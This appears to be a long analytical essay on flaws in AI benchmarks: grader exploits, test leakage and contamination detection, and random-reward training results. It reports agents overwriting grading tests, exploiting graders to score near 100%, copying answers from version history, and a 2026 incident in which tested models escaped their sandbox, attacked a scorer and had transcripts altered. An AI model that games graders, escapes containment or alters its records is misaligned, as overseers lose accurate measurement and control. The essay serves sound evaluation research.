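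These tasks do have a purpose, because leaving the database alone is the right response to an impossible request. But a single score can't distinguish an agent that understands the rules from one that is merely passive. Suppose two agents each complete 30% of the possible tasks, but one never acts on an impossible request and the other wrongly acts on half of them. Their overall scores would be about 57% and 38%, a 19-point gap even though they complete possible tasks equally often. Scoring possible and impossible requests separately would show where the gap comes from.

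SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, had a worse flaw. Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent could overwrite the tests meant to grade it and score 100% without completing any job.

A team at the University of California, Berkeley, found similar problems in eight major AI benchmarks. Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, reported in April that the team's agent scored 100% on five of them and roughly 100% on a sixth without solving a single task. It also scored about 98% on GAIA, a test of general assistants, and 73% on OSWorld, where agents operate a desktop computer.

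In May, *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the team's work to ten benchmarks and reported near-perfect scores on nine. An automated auditor found 219 flaws in all. Commonly, the agent shared an environment with the grader, could access the answers, or could change output that the grader relied on.

These results show only what an agent built to cheat can do, but there is also some evidence that published scores came from cheating. Wang and colleagues cite IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model with a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. It had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the projects' version history. Counting those tasks as failures would lower its score to about 61%.

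The paper includes a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions for people who build benchmarks, and a method that looks for flaws and repairs them in turn. On four benchmarks without fatal design flaws, the repairs reduced the share of exploitable tasks from nearly 100% to below 10%. But the same auditor guided the repairs and measured the result, so a different attacker might still find exploits it missed.

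A grader that gives no credit to the passive agent or the cheat may still accept wrong answers. KernelBench tests programs for graphics processors by running them on random numbers, always in the same shape and memory layout. Zhu and colleagues found that this overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 points. CVE-Bench, a security benchmark, gave credit for one type of attack if a certain command appeared in the database log, even if the database never ran it. This inflated scores by 32.5 points. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, a blog post, notes that the language model used as a judge in WebArena, a test of agents that use websites, can get sums as simple as 45 + 8 wrong. Testers can look for such weaknesses by submitting plausible answers they know are wrong.

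They should also submit answers they know to be right. In OSWorld, 13 of the 46 tasks that used the Chrome browser had stopped working because websites had changed since the benchmark's release. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this lowered one agent's score on the 46 tasks by 28 points. Thirteen broken tasks could not lower the score by more than that, so the figure is best treated as an upper limit. Without checking the grader, an outsider could easily have mistaken the drop for evidence that the agent had memorized the old websites.

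In ProgramBench, agents rebuild a program they can run but not read. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* explains that every test must pass on the original program and fail on a dummy. This check takes little effort and can be automated, but it doesn't catch an answer that is almost right or an agent that attacks the grader.

The checklist from Zhu and colleagues covers these problems more broadly. Its criteria include whether a task is solvable only by an agent with the skill in question, whether a passing result means that the agent really succeeded, and whether the benchmark's builders report its limitations. The checklist also calls for statistical significance and suitable baselines. Zhu and colleagues applied it to ten widely used benchmarks. Seven had flaws in the tasks, seven had flaws in the grading, and all ten fell short in reporting.

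Small grading errors can change rankings when scores are close. Zhu and colleagues cite work finding that agents could pass 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks with incorrect code. Correcting for such errors would change 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions. A developer who claims first place therefore needs to show that their system still ranks first after a reasonable change of grader.

### Simple and complex models on later data

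A complex model can learn more detail than a simple one, including detail that soon goes out of date. This gives some reason to expect its lead to shrink as the data change. Lukas (2026), in *Epistemic Compression*, tested the idea on 68,546 stays in intensive care between 2008 and 2019. The task was to predict which patients would die. The complex model was a neural network, and the simple one was logistic regression, which combines a few measurements chosen by experts into a probability. On the scale used, guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking of patients by risk scores 1:

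| | Earlier period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.954 | 0.760 |
| Logistic regression | 0.733 | 0.739 |
| Gap | 0.221 | 0.021 |

The network's lead shrank by about 90%, but the network was still ahead. Its lowest score in any period was also higher, at 0.740 compared with 0.716 for the regression. In the later period, the regression's improvement over guessing was 92% as large as the network's. A hospital might reasonably prefer the regression because its staff can inspect it, even though it was less accurate.

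The gap in the earlier period is probably far too large, because 0.954 is the network's score on its own training data. Some of the fall to 0.760 would have appeared even on new patients from the same years. If the network had scored, say, 0.79 on patients held back from the earlier period, the passage of time would account for only 0.03 of the fall. Without a measured score on such patients, no one can say how much the changing data hurt the network.

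Lukas also studied loans from LendingClub, an American lender. A deep learning model scored 0.720 on its training data and lost 0.039 on later loans. A boosted tree ensemble lost 0.020, and a logistic regression with eight inputs gained 0.020. The deep model lost 0.059 relative to the regression, although part of this may again be the ordinary difference between training data and new data. Hand's older comparison of bank loans is less affected by that difference because it measured both classifiers on new customers from the start. The more flexible model's lead faded there too.

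In both cases, Lukas picks the model whose score falls less as the winner. This is a poor way to choose a model, because a constant prediction, which scores 0.5 in every period, would beat the neural network by this standard. Stability is worth reporting, but a baseline is the better choice only if it scores well on the later data.

The paper also brings together published results from 15 fields. Simpler models outperformed complex ones in eight of the ten fields where conditions keep changing, such as medicine and finance, but complex models did better in all five stable fields, such as physics and games. Lukas describes this synthesis as exploratory, and the fields are not a representative sample.

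One of the two exceptions was predicting which psychiatric patients would return to hospital. The complex model did better on the held-out data, but a later analysis found that it had learned from medication times, which reflected when nurses changed shifts. Testing both models at a hospital with a different shift schedule would have shown how much of the complex model's lead depended on those times.

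## How a leaked benchmark distorts the comparison

A stress test can show that a system's lead over a baseline depends on familiar test items, but not how large the lead would be if neither had seen them. How much leakage distorts the lead depends on which of them has seen the items and how much each benefits. Leakage can enlarge a real gain, hide it, reverse it, or create the appearance of a gain where none exists.

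### A simple model of leakage

Suppose a system would solve a share p of a benchmark's items without any leakage. A random share ℓ of the items has leaked to it, and it gets a share r of those right, either by recalling the answer or by working it out. Its expected score is:

score = (1 − ℓ)p + ℓr = p + ℓ(r − p)

Leakage therefore adds ℓ(r − p) to the score. A system with a true ability of 70% scores 82.5% if half the items have leaked and it gets 95% of those right. The table applies the formula to both sides of a comparison, again with half the items leaked. The recall rate r is 95% except for the baseline in the last row, where it is 75%.

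| Who has seen the leaked items | True ability (system, baseline) | Score (system, baseline) | True gap | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the system | 70%, 60% | 82.5%, 60% | 10 | 22.5 |
| Only the baseline | 70%, 60% | 70%, 77.5% | 10 | −7.5 |
| Both | 70%, 60% | 82.5%, 77.5% | 10 | 5 |
| Both, but the baseline recalls less | 60%, 60% | 77.5%, 67.5% | 0 | 10 |

The system's lead more than doubles when only the system has seen the benchmark items. If only the baseline has seen them, the system appears to be worse, and a strict requirement to beat the baseline would rule out a real gain.

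When both sides have seen the leaked items, the lead is halved. The weaker side gains more from the leak because it would have missed more of those items. In the last row, the two sides are equally able and have seen the same items, but the system appears ten points better because it recalls them more reliably.

If the same items have leaked to both sides, a single formula covers the last two rows:

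measured gap = (1 − ℓ)(p_S − p_B) + ℓ(r_S − r_B)

Here S is the system and B is the baseline. The first term is the true gap, reduced in proportion to the leak. The second is the difference in their performance on leaked items, which can be large even if the true gap is zero.

A much smaller leak can matter when the claimed gain is small. Suppose the system's true lead is two points and only the baseline has seen leaked items. If the baseline answers 95% of the leaked items correctly and 60% of the rest, the lead disappears once about 6% of the items have leaked, which is 29 items on a test of 500.

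Confidence intervals don't correct for leakage, because they measure chance variation and leakage pushes the score in one direction. In the last row of the table, a 500-item test would give a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 15 points for the system's lead, assuming the two sides' errors are independent within each half of the test. That interval excludes zero, so the system would count as better by the usual standard. A larger test with the same share of leaked items would make this false result look more certain.

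The model assumes that the leaked items are as hard as the rest. Suppose a system with an average ability of 70% would solve 90% of the easier half of a test and 50% of the harder half. At a recall rate of 95%, leaking the easier half adds only 2.5 points to the score, while leaking the harder half adds 22.5.

It also assumes that leaked items don't help with the others, but a model trained on leaked problems with worked solutions may learn methods that it can use elsewhere. Leakage normally raises a score, but it can lower one if the leaked answers are wrong, because r may then be less than p.

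### Random rewards and leaked mathematics problems

Qwen2.5-Math-7B probably gained no new ability when training with random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points. In that experiment, reported in *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), each answer had a 50% chance of earning a reward, whether or not it was right. Rewarding correct answers added 29.1 points, so random rewards produced almost three quarters of that gain.

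The baseline was the same model before training, so any leaked problems had leaked to both versions. If random rewards taught the model no mathematics, the gap in scores would, under the simple model, have to come from a difference in recall.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested for leaked problems by giving models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and letting them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Meta's similarly sized Llama 3.1 8B. Neither model did so for any problem in a May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, which appeared after Qwen2.5.

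One MATH-500 problem asks how many integers n greater than 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. The researchers gave a related model, Qwen2.5-7B, only the start of the question, cut off before any mention of 2²⁴ or powers. The model supplied the rest of the question and then the correct answer, 7.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also answered 53.6% of the truncated problems correctly, while Llama answered 2.4%. That comparison exaggerates the difference because this version of Llama solved only 1.6% of the complete problems. A version of Llama trained to follow instructions is a fairer comparison. It solved 43.6% of the complete problems and 15.0% of the truncated ones, and Qwen's score on the truncated problems is still more than three times as high.

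A general ability to guess how a text continues doesn't explain Qwen's results on MATH-500. Tu and colleagues tested this with SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. Given the first 80% of each question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 12.5% of them exactly, while a Llama model completed 19.9%.

To see what random rewards do without leakage, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates new arithmetic problems, called RandomCalculation. The program takes whole numbers from 0 to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, and combines them at random using addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. It produced 20 sets of 1,000 problems, which take between one and 20 steps to solve.

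The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 five-step problems and tested it on the other 300, then did the same with ten-step problems. Many answers are long decimals that the model almost never gets exactly right, so the reward for accuracy ranged from 0 to 1 depending on how close the answer was. If the correct answer was 100, an answer of 100.4 received a reward of about 0.80.

With accurate rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually beat the untrained model's best of 16 attempts. With random rewards, training was unstable and produced small, unreliable improvements on five-step problems that mostly disappeared on ten-step ones. Rewarding inaccuracy quickly ruined the model's performance.

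Wu and colleagues conclude that leakage caused the gain on MATH-500 and that this experiment rules out strong mathematical ability as the explanation. The second claim goes too far, because leakage isn't the only difference between RandomCalculation and MATH-500. Its long sums require accurate arithmetic, whereas competition problems often depend on choosing the right method. Random rewards might help a model use a method it already knows without making its arithmetic more accurate.

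New competition problems would be a better control. In Shao and colleagues' tests on the AIME, random rewards added 10.2 points on the 2024 exam. On the 2025 exam, which was too recent to be in the models' training data, rewards not based on correct answers changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points. Leakage of the 2024 exam would produce this gap, but the evidence is modest because each exam has only 30 questions and the 2025 questions may be harder.

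### Other explanations for the gain

Part of the reported gain probably came from a starting score that was too low, as Chandak and colleagues argued. Wu and colleagues found that the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% with its chat template, the standard text that surrounds a user's question, and 72.2% without it. Shao and colleagues' model reached about 71% after training with random rewards, so on these figures the untrained model was already as good when prompted without the template.

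This explanation doesn't rule out leakage, because the template also affects recall. On the truncated problems, the untrained model got 20.2% right with the template and 53.6% without it, a 2.7-fold increase. On complete problems, removing the template raised the score only 1.4-fold. The template may have suppressed recall, and training with random rewards may have restored it.

Random rewards can have this effect because of a detail in the training algorithm, GRPO. For each question, GRPO compares the rewards of several answers. It makes the tokens in higher-scoring answers more likely and those in lower-scoring ones less likely. If the rewards are random, these changes cancel out on average.

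But GRPO also uses clipping, which discourages a token's probability from moving too far in one round of training. The limits are typically 20% above and below its old value. Once the probability is outside a limit, GRPO applies only changes that bring it back.

A token with a probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, which roughly balance each other. A token with a probability of 0.85 has limits of 0.68 and 1.02. No probability can reach 1.02, so only the lower limit takes effect, and it pushes the probability up. Over many rounds, random rewards therefore reinforce whatever the model was already likely to write. When Shao and colleagues removed the clipping, random rewards no longer reliably improved performance.

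The main disagreement is about what the training reinforces. Wu and colleagues believe it reinforces memorized answers. Shao and colleagues point to the model's habit of writing Python code as it reasons, even though it can't run the code. Before training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers to MATH-500 contained Python. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. After training with random rewards, the share containing Python rose to as much as 95.6%.

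An experiment with a simple prompt supports this account. When Shao and colleagues made every answer begin with a sentence proposing to use Python, the untrained model's score rose from 49.4% to 64.4%, which is 15 of the 21.4 points. The same prompt lowered the scores of the Llama models they tried. They also report that Qwen still answers correctly when the numbers in a familiar problem change, which it couldn't do by repeating a stored answer. But it stops using code when the problem's story changes, so the habit of using code may come from material close to the benchmark.

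In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), a different group, challenge the leakage explanation most directly. They argue that random rewards help when a model is already good at a type of task, whether or not the test has leaked. They measure how good a model is at a task by the chance that at least one of several attempts is correct.

Their main evidence is the Operation part of KOR-Bench, a set of reasoning tasks designed to depend little on prior knowledge. Neither Qwen2.5-7B nor Llama 3.1 8B Instruct could complete any of its truncated questions exactly. Random rewards still improved both models:

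| Rewards used in training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 27.2% | 60.4% |
| Expected answer format | 37.2% | 68.8% |
| Random | 53.6% | 69.2% |
| Correct answers | 82.4% | 76.0% |

These results are good evidence that random rewards can raise a score without leakage. They don't rule out an effect of leakage on MATH-500, although *Mirage or Method?* states that contamination is not the underlying cause. A model could benefit from leaked answers on one benchmark and from a better choice of method on another.

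Some of the improvement may also come from low starting scores. For Llama, rewarding only the answer format added 8.4 points, almost as much as the 8.8 from random rewards. For Qwen, the format accounted for 10.0 of 26.4 points, so something else must have contributed. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-7B's score in the paper rose from 40.8% to 57.5% after random rewards. But Wu and colleagues, in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, measured 67.6% for the untrained model without its chat template. The Operation scores also need to be checked for a low starting score.

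When the untrained Llama answered each Operation question 16 times, its most common answer was right 73.6% of the time. The model trained with random rewards scored 69.2% in one attempt. Qwen's most common answer was right 46.0% of the time, compared with 27.2% for a single attempt. Much of the ability was therefore present before training, as *Mirage or Method?* argues.

Its rule for predicting where random rewards will help is less convincing. The paper classifies both SynLogic, a set of logic puzzles, and BBH as poor fits, but with random rewards, Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 1.5% to 10.2% on SynLogic and fell from 45.2% to 32.7% on BBH.

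In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence of recall inside the model. They tracked perplexity, which is low when a model assigns a high probability to a piece of text. As training with incorrect rewards continued, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's perplexity on MATH-500 answers fell while its perplexity on the full text rose. Llama's perplexity rose on both. The researchers could also raise or lower the trained Qwen model's score on contaminated problems by adjusting specific components in its middle layers.

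This supports the idea that training made stored answers easier to retrieve, but the choice of examples weakens the evidence. Yan and colleagues treated a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterward. The model's answer could also have changed from wrong to right because of a better answer format, a different method or luck.

They also include MinervaMath among the contaminated benchmarks because its scores changed so much. Yet Wu and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60% of each of the benchmark's 272 problems, it completed only one exactly. Either the leaked versions were worded differently, or MinervaMath is another case in which spurious rewards improved scores without leaked answers.

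*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also studies random rewards and clipping. It reports that none of its training datasets appears among the published sources for Qwen2.5-Math, and takes this as a sign that those datasets are clean. That check is useful, but the greater concern is whether Qwen was originally trained on the test problems. A list of sources may not reveal every copy of a problem on the web.

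If recall caused the gain, it should appear mainly on the MATH-500 problems that Qwen can complete when given only part of the text. If answer format or a preference for Python caused it, scores on the other problems should improve too. A tester could compare the two groups after matching them for difficulty, since leaked problems may also be easier.

If leakage were the only cause of the 21.4-point overall gain, the model's success rate on the 54.6% of problems that leaked would have to rise by 39 points. That is a large change, and the evidence about prompts and Python makes a mixture of causes more plausible. However, the researchers largely agree that random rewards didn't teach the model new mathematics. In a February 2026 revision of their abstract, Shao and colleagues write that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

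### Which baselines resist leakage

A baseline resists leakage if it could not have learned from the test items. A constant prediction meets this condition. So does a linear model or tree ensemble trained from scratch on the benchmark's official training set, provided that set contains no copies of the test items and the builder doesn't use test scores to choose between versions. A hand-written rule is safe only if its author hasn't studied the test.

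Leakage can affect any pretrained model, however simple the prompt. It can also affect a majority vote over the model's answers, a small model trained on a larger one's output, or a conventional model whose inputs include descriptions that a pretrained model produced. The boosted trees that used such descriptions of genes, for example, are a simple method, but one of their sources of information is hard to inspect.

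A clean baseline doesn't make the comparison fair if the system has seen the test. It produces the first case in the table, in which the system's lead is too large. But it does make some results easier to interpret. Assuming leakage never lowers a score, and leaving chance aside, the possible conclusions are:

| Who may have seen the test | If the system scores higher | If the system does not score higher |
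|---|---|---|
| Only the system | The gain may be due to leakage | The system has shown no gain, and leakage can't be the reason |
| Only the baseline | The gain is real and may be larger than it looks | A real gain may be hidden |
| Both | The gain may be real or due to better recall | A real gain may be hidden |

A tie with a clean, simple baseline is therefore strong evidence against a claimed gain, even when nobody knows what data the system was trained on. This makes these baselines worth running wherever they can perform reasonably well, as they often do on tabular data. They are less useful for competition mathematics or programming, where a model trained from scratch on a benchmark's own examples would probably solve very few problems and almost any pretrained system would beat it.

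For those tasks, the informative baseline is usually another pretrained model, and the tester has to either accept the risk of leakage or find test items that neither model has seen.

### Why sharing a base model is not enough

Using the same pretrained model on both sides removes one source of unfairness, because each side has then seen the same items. But even if both sides recall those items equally well, the measured gap is smaller than the true one, as in the third case. Recall also often differs between the sides, because prompts, further training and added software all affect it.

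Changing only the chat template can greatly change a model's score. With identical weights, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 20.2% of truncated problems in one format and 53.6% in another. If developers tested their system in the second format and the baseline in the first, their system would have an advantage on leaked problems as well as in presentation.

Further training can also reduce recall. Wu and colleagues tested the instruction-following version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B without a template. It solved 83.6% of the complete problems, up from 72.2% for the original model, but only 31.8% of the truncated ones, down from 53.6%. If it had also become worse at recalling answers to the complete problems, its true improvement would be larger than the 11.4 points measured.

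The newer Qwen3 models show a similar pattern. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen3-14B-Base reproduced the rest exactly for 43.6% of them, and the finished Qwen3-14B did so for 7.4%. The finished model may have lost some of its memory of the problems, or it may be less likely to continue an unfinished question. Either way, testers can't assume that the two models recall leaked items equally well.

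Adding software to a model can change how well it recalls leaked answers without changing its weights. Suppose a model correctly answers 60% of new yes-or-no questions and 75% of leaked ones. If its errors are independent, a majority vote over five answers raises these rates to about 68% and 90%. The true gain from voting is about eight points, but it would appear to be about 11 on a test where half the questions had leaked.

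For reinforcement learning, Shao and colleagues recommend adding random rewards and format rewards as baselines. Both train the same base model, so they can reveal gains that don't depend on information about correct answers. On MATH-500, rewarding correct answers added 7.7 points more than random rewards did. Some of that difference could still come from better recall, because this training may make memorized answers easier to retrieve.

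Shao and colleagues also recommend testing a training method on models from different families. *Mirage or Method?* reports that correct rewards raised Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's MATH-500 score from 32.5% to 38.6%, while random rewards lowered it to 26.8%. A developer who had tried random rewards on both Qwen and Llama would have seen that the gain on Qwen didn't carry over.

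## Finding leaks and repairing the comparison

Developers rarely publish all their training data, so testers usually have to infer whether a model has seen a benchmark. The table lists the main ways to do this, starting with the one that needs the most access. (A model's loss on a text is low when the model assigns that text a high probability.)

| Method | What the tester needs | What it can miss | What can cause a false alarm |
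|---|---|---|---|
| Search the training data for test items | The complete training data | Rephrased or translated items | Passages that many web pages quote |
| Compare the loss on test items with the loss on similar unseen items | The probabilities the model assigns to text | Leaks that later training has hidden | Test items that are easier to predict than the unseen ones |
| Cut an item short and let the model complete it | The model's text | Answers learned without the exact wording | Items with formulaic endings |
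| Give the model one item and see whether it recites others | The model's text, continued past its answer | Items the model knows but doesn't recite | Items that are near copies of each other |
| Compare scores on old and fresh items | Scores only | Leaks that also help with the fresh items | Fresh items that are harder |

### Text searches and loss

A text search usually looks for long runs of words that appear in both a test item and the training data, so it misses paraphrased items. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) cites an experiment in which such filters missed rephrased test items, and training on those items raised a model with 13 billion parameters to GPT-4's level. The paper classifies leaks by the countermeasures that fail to stop them.

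Loss can reveal a leak even when the training data is secret, but later training may hide the signal. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, tested ten detectors on models they had deliberately contaminated. They randomly split six reasoning benchmarks into halves and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on clean data plus one half of the test questions, with worked solutions from a stronger model. The contaminated model averaged 47.2% on the six benchmarks, compared with 38.4% for one trained only on the clean data.

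The detectors had to tell the seen half from the unseen half. Their score, AUROC, is the probability that a detector rates a random seen item as more suspicious than a random unseen one, so guessing gives 50%. Plain loss scored 75.5%, and the best detector, LiRA, which also uses a reference model, scored 89.1%.

A short round of reinforcement learning on clean problems lowered these figures to 61.3% and 80.1%. After 156 training steps, plain loss and two related methods were close to guessing. Developers of reasoning models often train for much longer.

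Most of the inflation remained, however, and the contaminated model still averaged 45.6%. Wang and colleagues put the remaining inflation at 7.1 points, but they compared the contaminated model after reinforcement learning with the clean model before it. The clean model scored 40.5% after the same reinforcement learning, so comparing both models after it gives about 5 points.

The researchers trace the hiding effect to clipping, a feature of the training algorithm that also helps random rewards raise a score. Their analysis suggests that clipping lets the model's confidence on unseen problems catch up with its confidence on leaked ones, which narrows the difference in loss. Without clipping, the accuracy of plain loss at detecting leaks fell by only about two points, instead of 14. Because reinforcement learning is a common step in building reasoning models, developers could hide a leak without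 meaning to.

Detection was even harder when the contamination came at the end of training. Wang and colleagues trained four finished reasoning models on half of the test questions, again with worked solutions. Average scores rose by 2.7 to 11.8 points, but LiRA's AUROC was only 52% to 66%, depending on the model. The models had also become more confident on the unseen half, which left little difference between the halves to detect.

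These figures measure how well a detector classifies single items, but a tester usually wants to know whether the benchmark as a whole has leaked. Pooling items makes weak signals more useful. With 250 seen and 250 unseen items, an AUROC of 61% is more than four standard errors above guessing. With 15 of each, as in one year's AIME, it is about one standard error above. Finding comparable unseen items is harder, because outsiders seldom have them unless the benchmark's builders held back a random part of it from the start.

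### Truncated and recited items

Completing truncated problems provided the main evidence that MATH-500 had leaked to Qwen. But this test gives the model part of the item, which leaves room for other explanations. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* uses a stricter test:

1. Give the model a few solved examples and one test question.
2. Let it keep writing after it has answered, until it reaches a length limit.
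3. Search its output for other items from the same test that were not in the prompt.
4. Count an item as leaked only if the question, any answer options and the reference answer all match, ignoring capitals and spacing.

The researchers applied this to four base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, on 20 benchmarks. The preprint is new, so its figures still need independent checks, but the differences between models are very large:

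| Base model | HumanEval | OpenBookQA | GSM8K | GPQA-Main |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) | 96.3% | 85.4% | 80.1% | 34.6% |
| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 73.8% | 0% | 4.4% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 6.7% | 0% | 5.1% | 0% |

After solving one HumanEval problem, ERNIE wrote out the next four in order, each with the benchmark's own solution. It also reproduced a misspelling, "examble". Exposure to the test is by far the most likely explanation.

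The WinoGrande benchmark produced false alarms. It consists of paired sentences that differ in one word and have opposite answers, so a model that sees one sentence can easily write the other. All four models "recited" 13% to 14% of it, but the researchers don't count this as evidence of leakage.

A model that passes a recitation test, because it reproduces none of a benchmark's text, may still know the answers. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan et al., 2025) trained models on documents about invented events and then asked them questions about those events. Models can learn such facts without being able to reproduce any document word for word, and they learned them better from varied documents than from short, structured lists. A model could learn a benchmark's answers in the same way, from several web pages that discuss them.

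Models can also memorize text without learning to use the facts in it, as appeared to happen when invented documents made up half or all of the training data. Recitation is therefore strong evidence that a model saw an item, but weaker evidence that seeing it raised the score.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also follows up Schaeffer and Räuker's report that a coding agent, Kimi K3.1, recalled secret grading rules. In 23.3% of attempts, K3.1 stated rules from Terminal-Bench's hidden tests as if they were its instructions, which its predecessor, K3, never did. When a task file was edited to contradict one of these rules, K3.1 kept following the old rule.

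In the replication, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated apparent hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks while working normally, compared with 1 for K3. When the researchers supplied the start of its reasoning and asked it to list its instructions, it did so on 34 of 66 tasks, compared with 6 for K3. On a task that asks for a four-part harmonization in the style of a Bach chorale, K3.1 Pro listed the four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks, although the task doesn't mention any.

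That example is weaker evidence than it looks, because harmony textbooks give standard ranges for the four voices. An automatic judge also decided what counted as a hidden rule. K3's lower figures partly control for both problems, but a more capable successor might be better at guessing conventional rules. The edited task is more convincing, because a sensible guess would follow the new instructions.

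### Marking leaked items wrong

Having found which items a model can recite, the researchers recalculate its score with all of them marked wrong. They call the result the Anti-Hack score. If a share ℓ of the items leaked and the model solves a share p of the rest, then:

adjusted score = (1 − ℓ)p

Even a perfect model can't get an adjusted score above 1 − ℓ. ERNIE recited 158 of HumanEval's 164 problems, so its score falls from 100% to 3.66%, the highest adjusted score it could have received. Dropping the 158 problems instead leaves six, all of which ERNIE solved. Neither 3.66% nor 100% measures its ability. A model that solves 61% of such problems would solve all six about one time in 20.

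The same choice matters on ERNIE's other benchmarks. The last column follows by arithmetic from the published figures:

| Benchmark | Share recited | Original score | Recited items marked wrong | Recited items dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 96.3% | 100% | 3.7% | 100% (6 items left) |
| OpenBookQA | 85.4% | 98.6% | 14.2% | 97% (73 left) |
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 91.2% | 17.2% | about 86% (about 260 left) |
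| GPQA-Main | 34.6% | 59.2% | 32.8% | 50% (293 left) |
| MMLU | 6.9% | 86.9% | 80.6% | about 86.5% (about 13,100 left) |

On GPQA-Main, ERNIE solved 76% of the items it could recite and 50% of the others. Its original score put it eight points ahead of DeepSeek and MiMo, which both scored 50.9%, so the leak may account for the whole lead. On OpenBookQA, it solved 99% of the recited items and 97% of the rest. The leak may have barely affected its score there, yet the adjusted score is 84 points lower.

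The adjusted score also depends on the matching rule. HumanEval+ contains the same 164 problems as HumanEval, with more tests and, in some cases, different reference solutions. ERNIE recited 98.8% of the HumanEval+ questions but only 6.1% with the matching solution, so its adjusted score is 78.7% on HumanEval+ and 3.7% on HumanEval.

Marking the recited items wrong lowers ERNIE's average over all 20 benchmarks from 85.2%, the highest of the four models, to 68.6%, the lowest. If those items are excluded instead, I roughly calculate that ERNIE averages about 84%, still some four points ahead of the others. The adjusted averages also include the WinoGrande false alarms, which cause over a third of the small penalties for DeepSeek and Hy3.

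Dropping recited items has its own bias, because a model that can recite most of a test has probably seen some of the items it didn't recite. A fair comparison would at least drop every item that either side recited from both sides' results and calculate the paired gap on the rest. This is pointless if only six items remain, but it can be informative with several hundred.

The adjusted score is still useful as a lower limit. If a system beats the baseline's original score even after every item it recited is marked wrong, those items can't explain its lead.

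### Answers found during a test

An agent that has never seen a benchmark can still find the answers while taking it. Angulo and colleagues distinguish three places where it might find them, which are the test environment (in a project's version history, for instance), the web, and behind a security barrier that the agent has to break through. Releasing a benchmark after a model's training has ended doesn't prevent any of these leaks. The benchmark's builders also can't guarantee that future runs will be free of them, because the risk depends on the agent and its tools.

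In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets. Accounts differ on whether the break-in gave them the answers. According to Angulo and colleagues, OpenAI first said that it did, while independent investigators found that the attack was aimed at the scorer. The investigators also found that the agents' transcripts had been altered, so a tester needs a separate record of network activity.

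This kind of leakage easily favors the claimed system, because elaborate agents often have web access that simple baselines lack. Suppose an agent scores 80% with web access and 68% without it, while a plain model scores 60%. The agent leads by 20 points with web access and by 8 without it, and the 12-point difference may come from legitimate research, copied answers or both. The tester should read the transcripts, block any page that contains the benchmark's answers, and rerun the affected items. Telling an agent not to look up answers isn't a reliable control. If the claim is about the agent's method, the baseline should get the same web access.

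### Private, fresh and rewritten items

Keeping a test private stops its items from entering training data, but Angulo and colleagues identify four other ways a test can leak. The training data may include the documents on which the items are based, as when a private genetics test draws on published case reports. It may also include the outcome of an event the model is supposed to predict. The items may follow a pattern so familiar that the model can answer without the intended reasoning. Or an agent may find the answers during the test.

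Keeping a test private also may not keep it useful for longer. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They call a benchmark saturated when its top models score near the highest level reached so far and chance could explain the differences between them. They found high or very high saturation in 29 of the 60, with no meaningful difference between public and private benchmarks.

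But only four of the benchmarks were private. If each had the same 48% chance of saturation as the sample overall, there would be about a 7% chance that none of the four was saturated. So even if none had been, that would have been weak evidence that private tests last longer. Models can also saturate a private test by getting better at the task, so the finding isn't evidence that private tests fail to prevent leaks.

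The saturation categories depend heavily on the number of items used to calculate chance variation. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues calculate it as if a test had only the square root of its actual number of items, so a test with 10,000 items counts as having 100. Using the actual numbers leaves only 18% of the benchmarks in the same category, although their order changes little.

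Fresh test items protect more directly against leaks. LiveBench draws on recent sources, and *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) describes it as limiting contamination. A fair comparison needs items newer than the training data of both the system and the baseline. The facts behind the items may also need to be new, because a question written this month can rest on a discovery from five years ago.

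The main obstacle to replacing a test is cost. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that the 448 questions in GPQA cost over $120,000 to produce, or about $270 each. At that rate, each replacement of a 1,000-question test would cost about $270,000. Programs can generate arithmetic problems for almost nothing, but those problems cover a much narrower range of skills.

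Rewriting old items is cheaper, and the same study tested 20 ways of doing it. The researchers chose ten models that showed no sign of having seen five benchmarks, then contaminated them by training on the test items. They measured two things:

fidelity = share of items on which the clean model gets the same result before and after rewriting

resistance = share of rewritten items on which the clean and contaminated models get the same result

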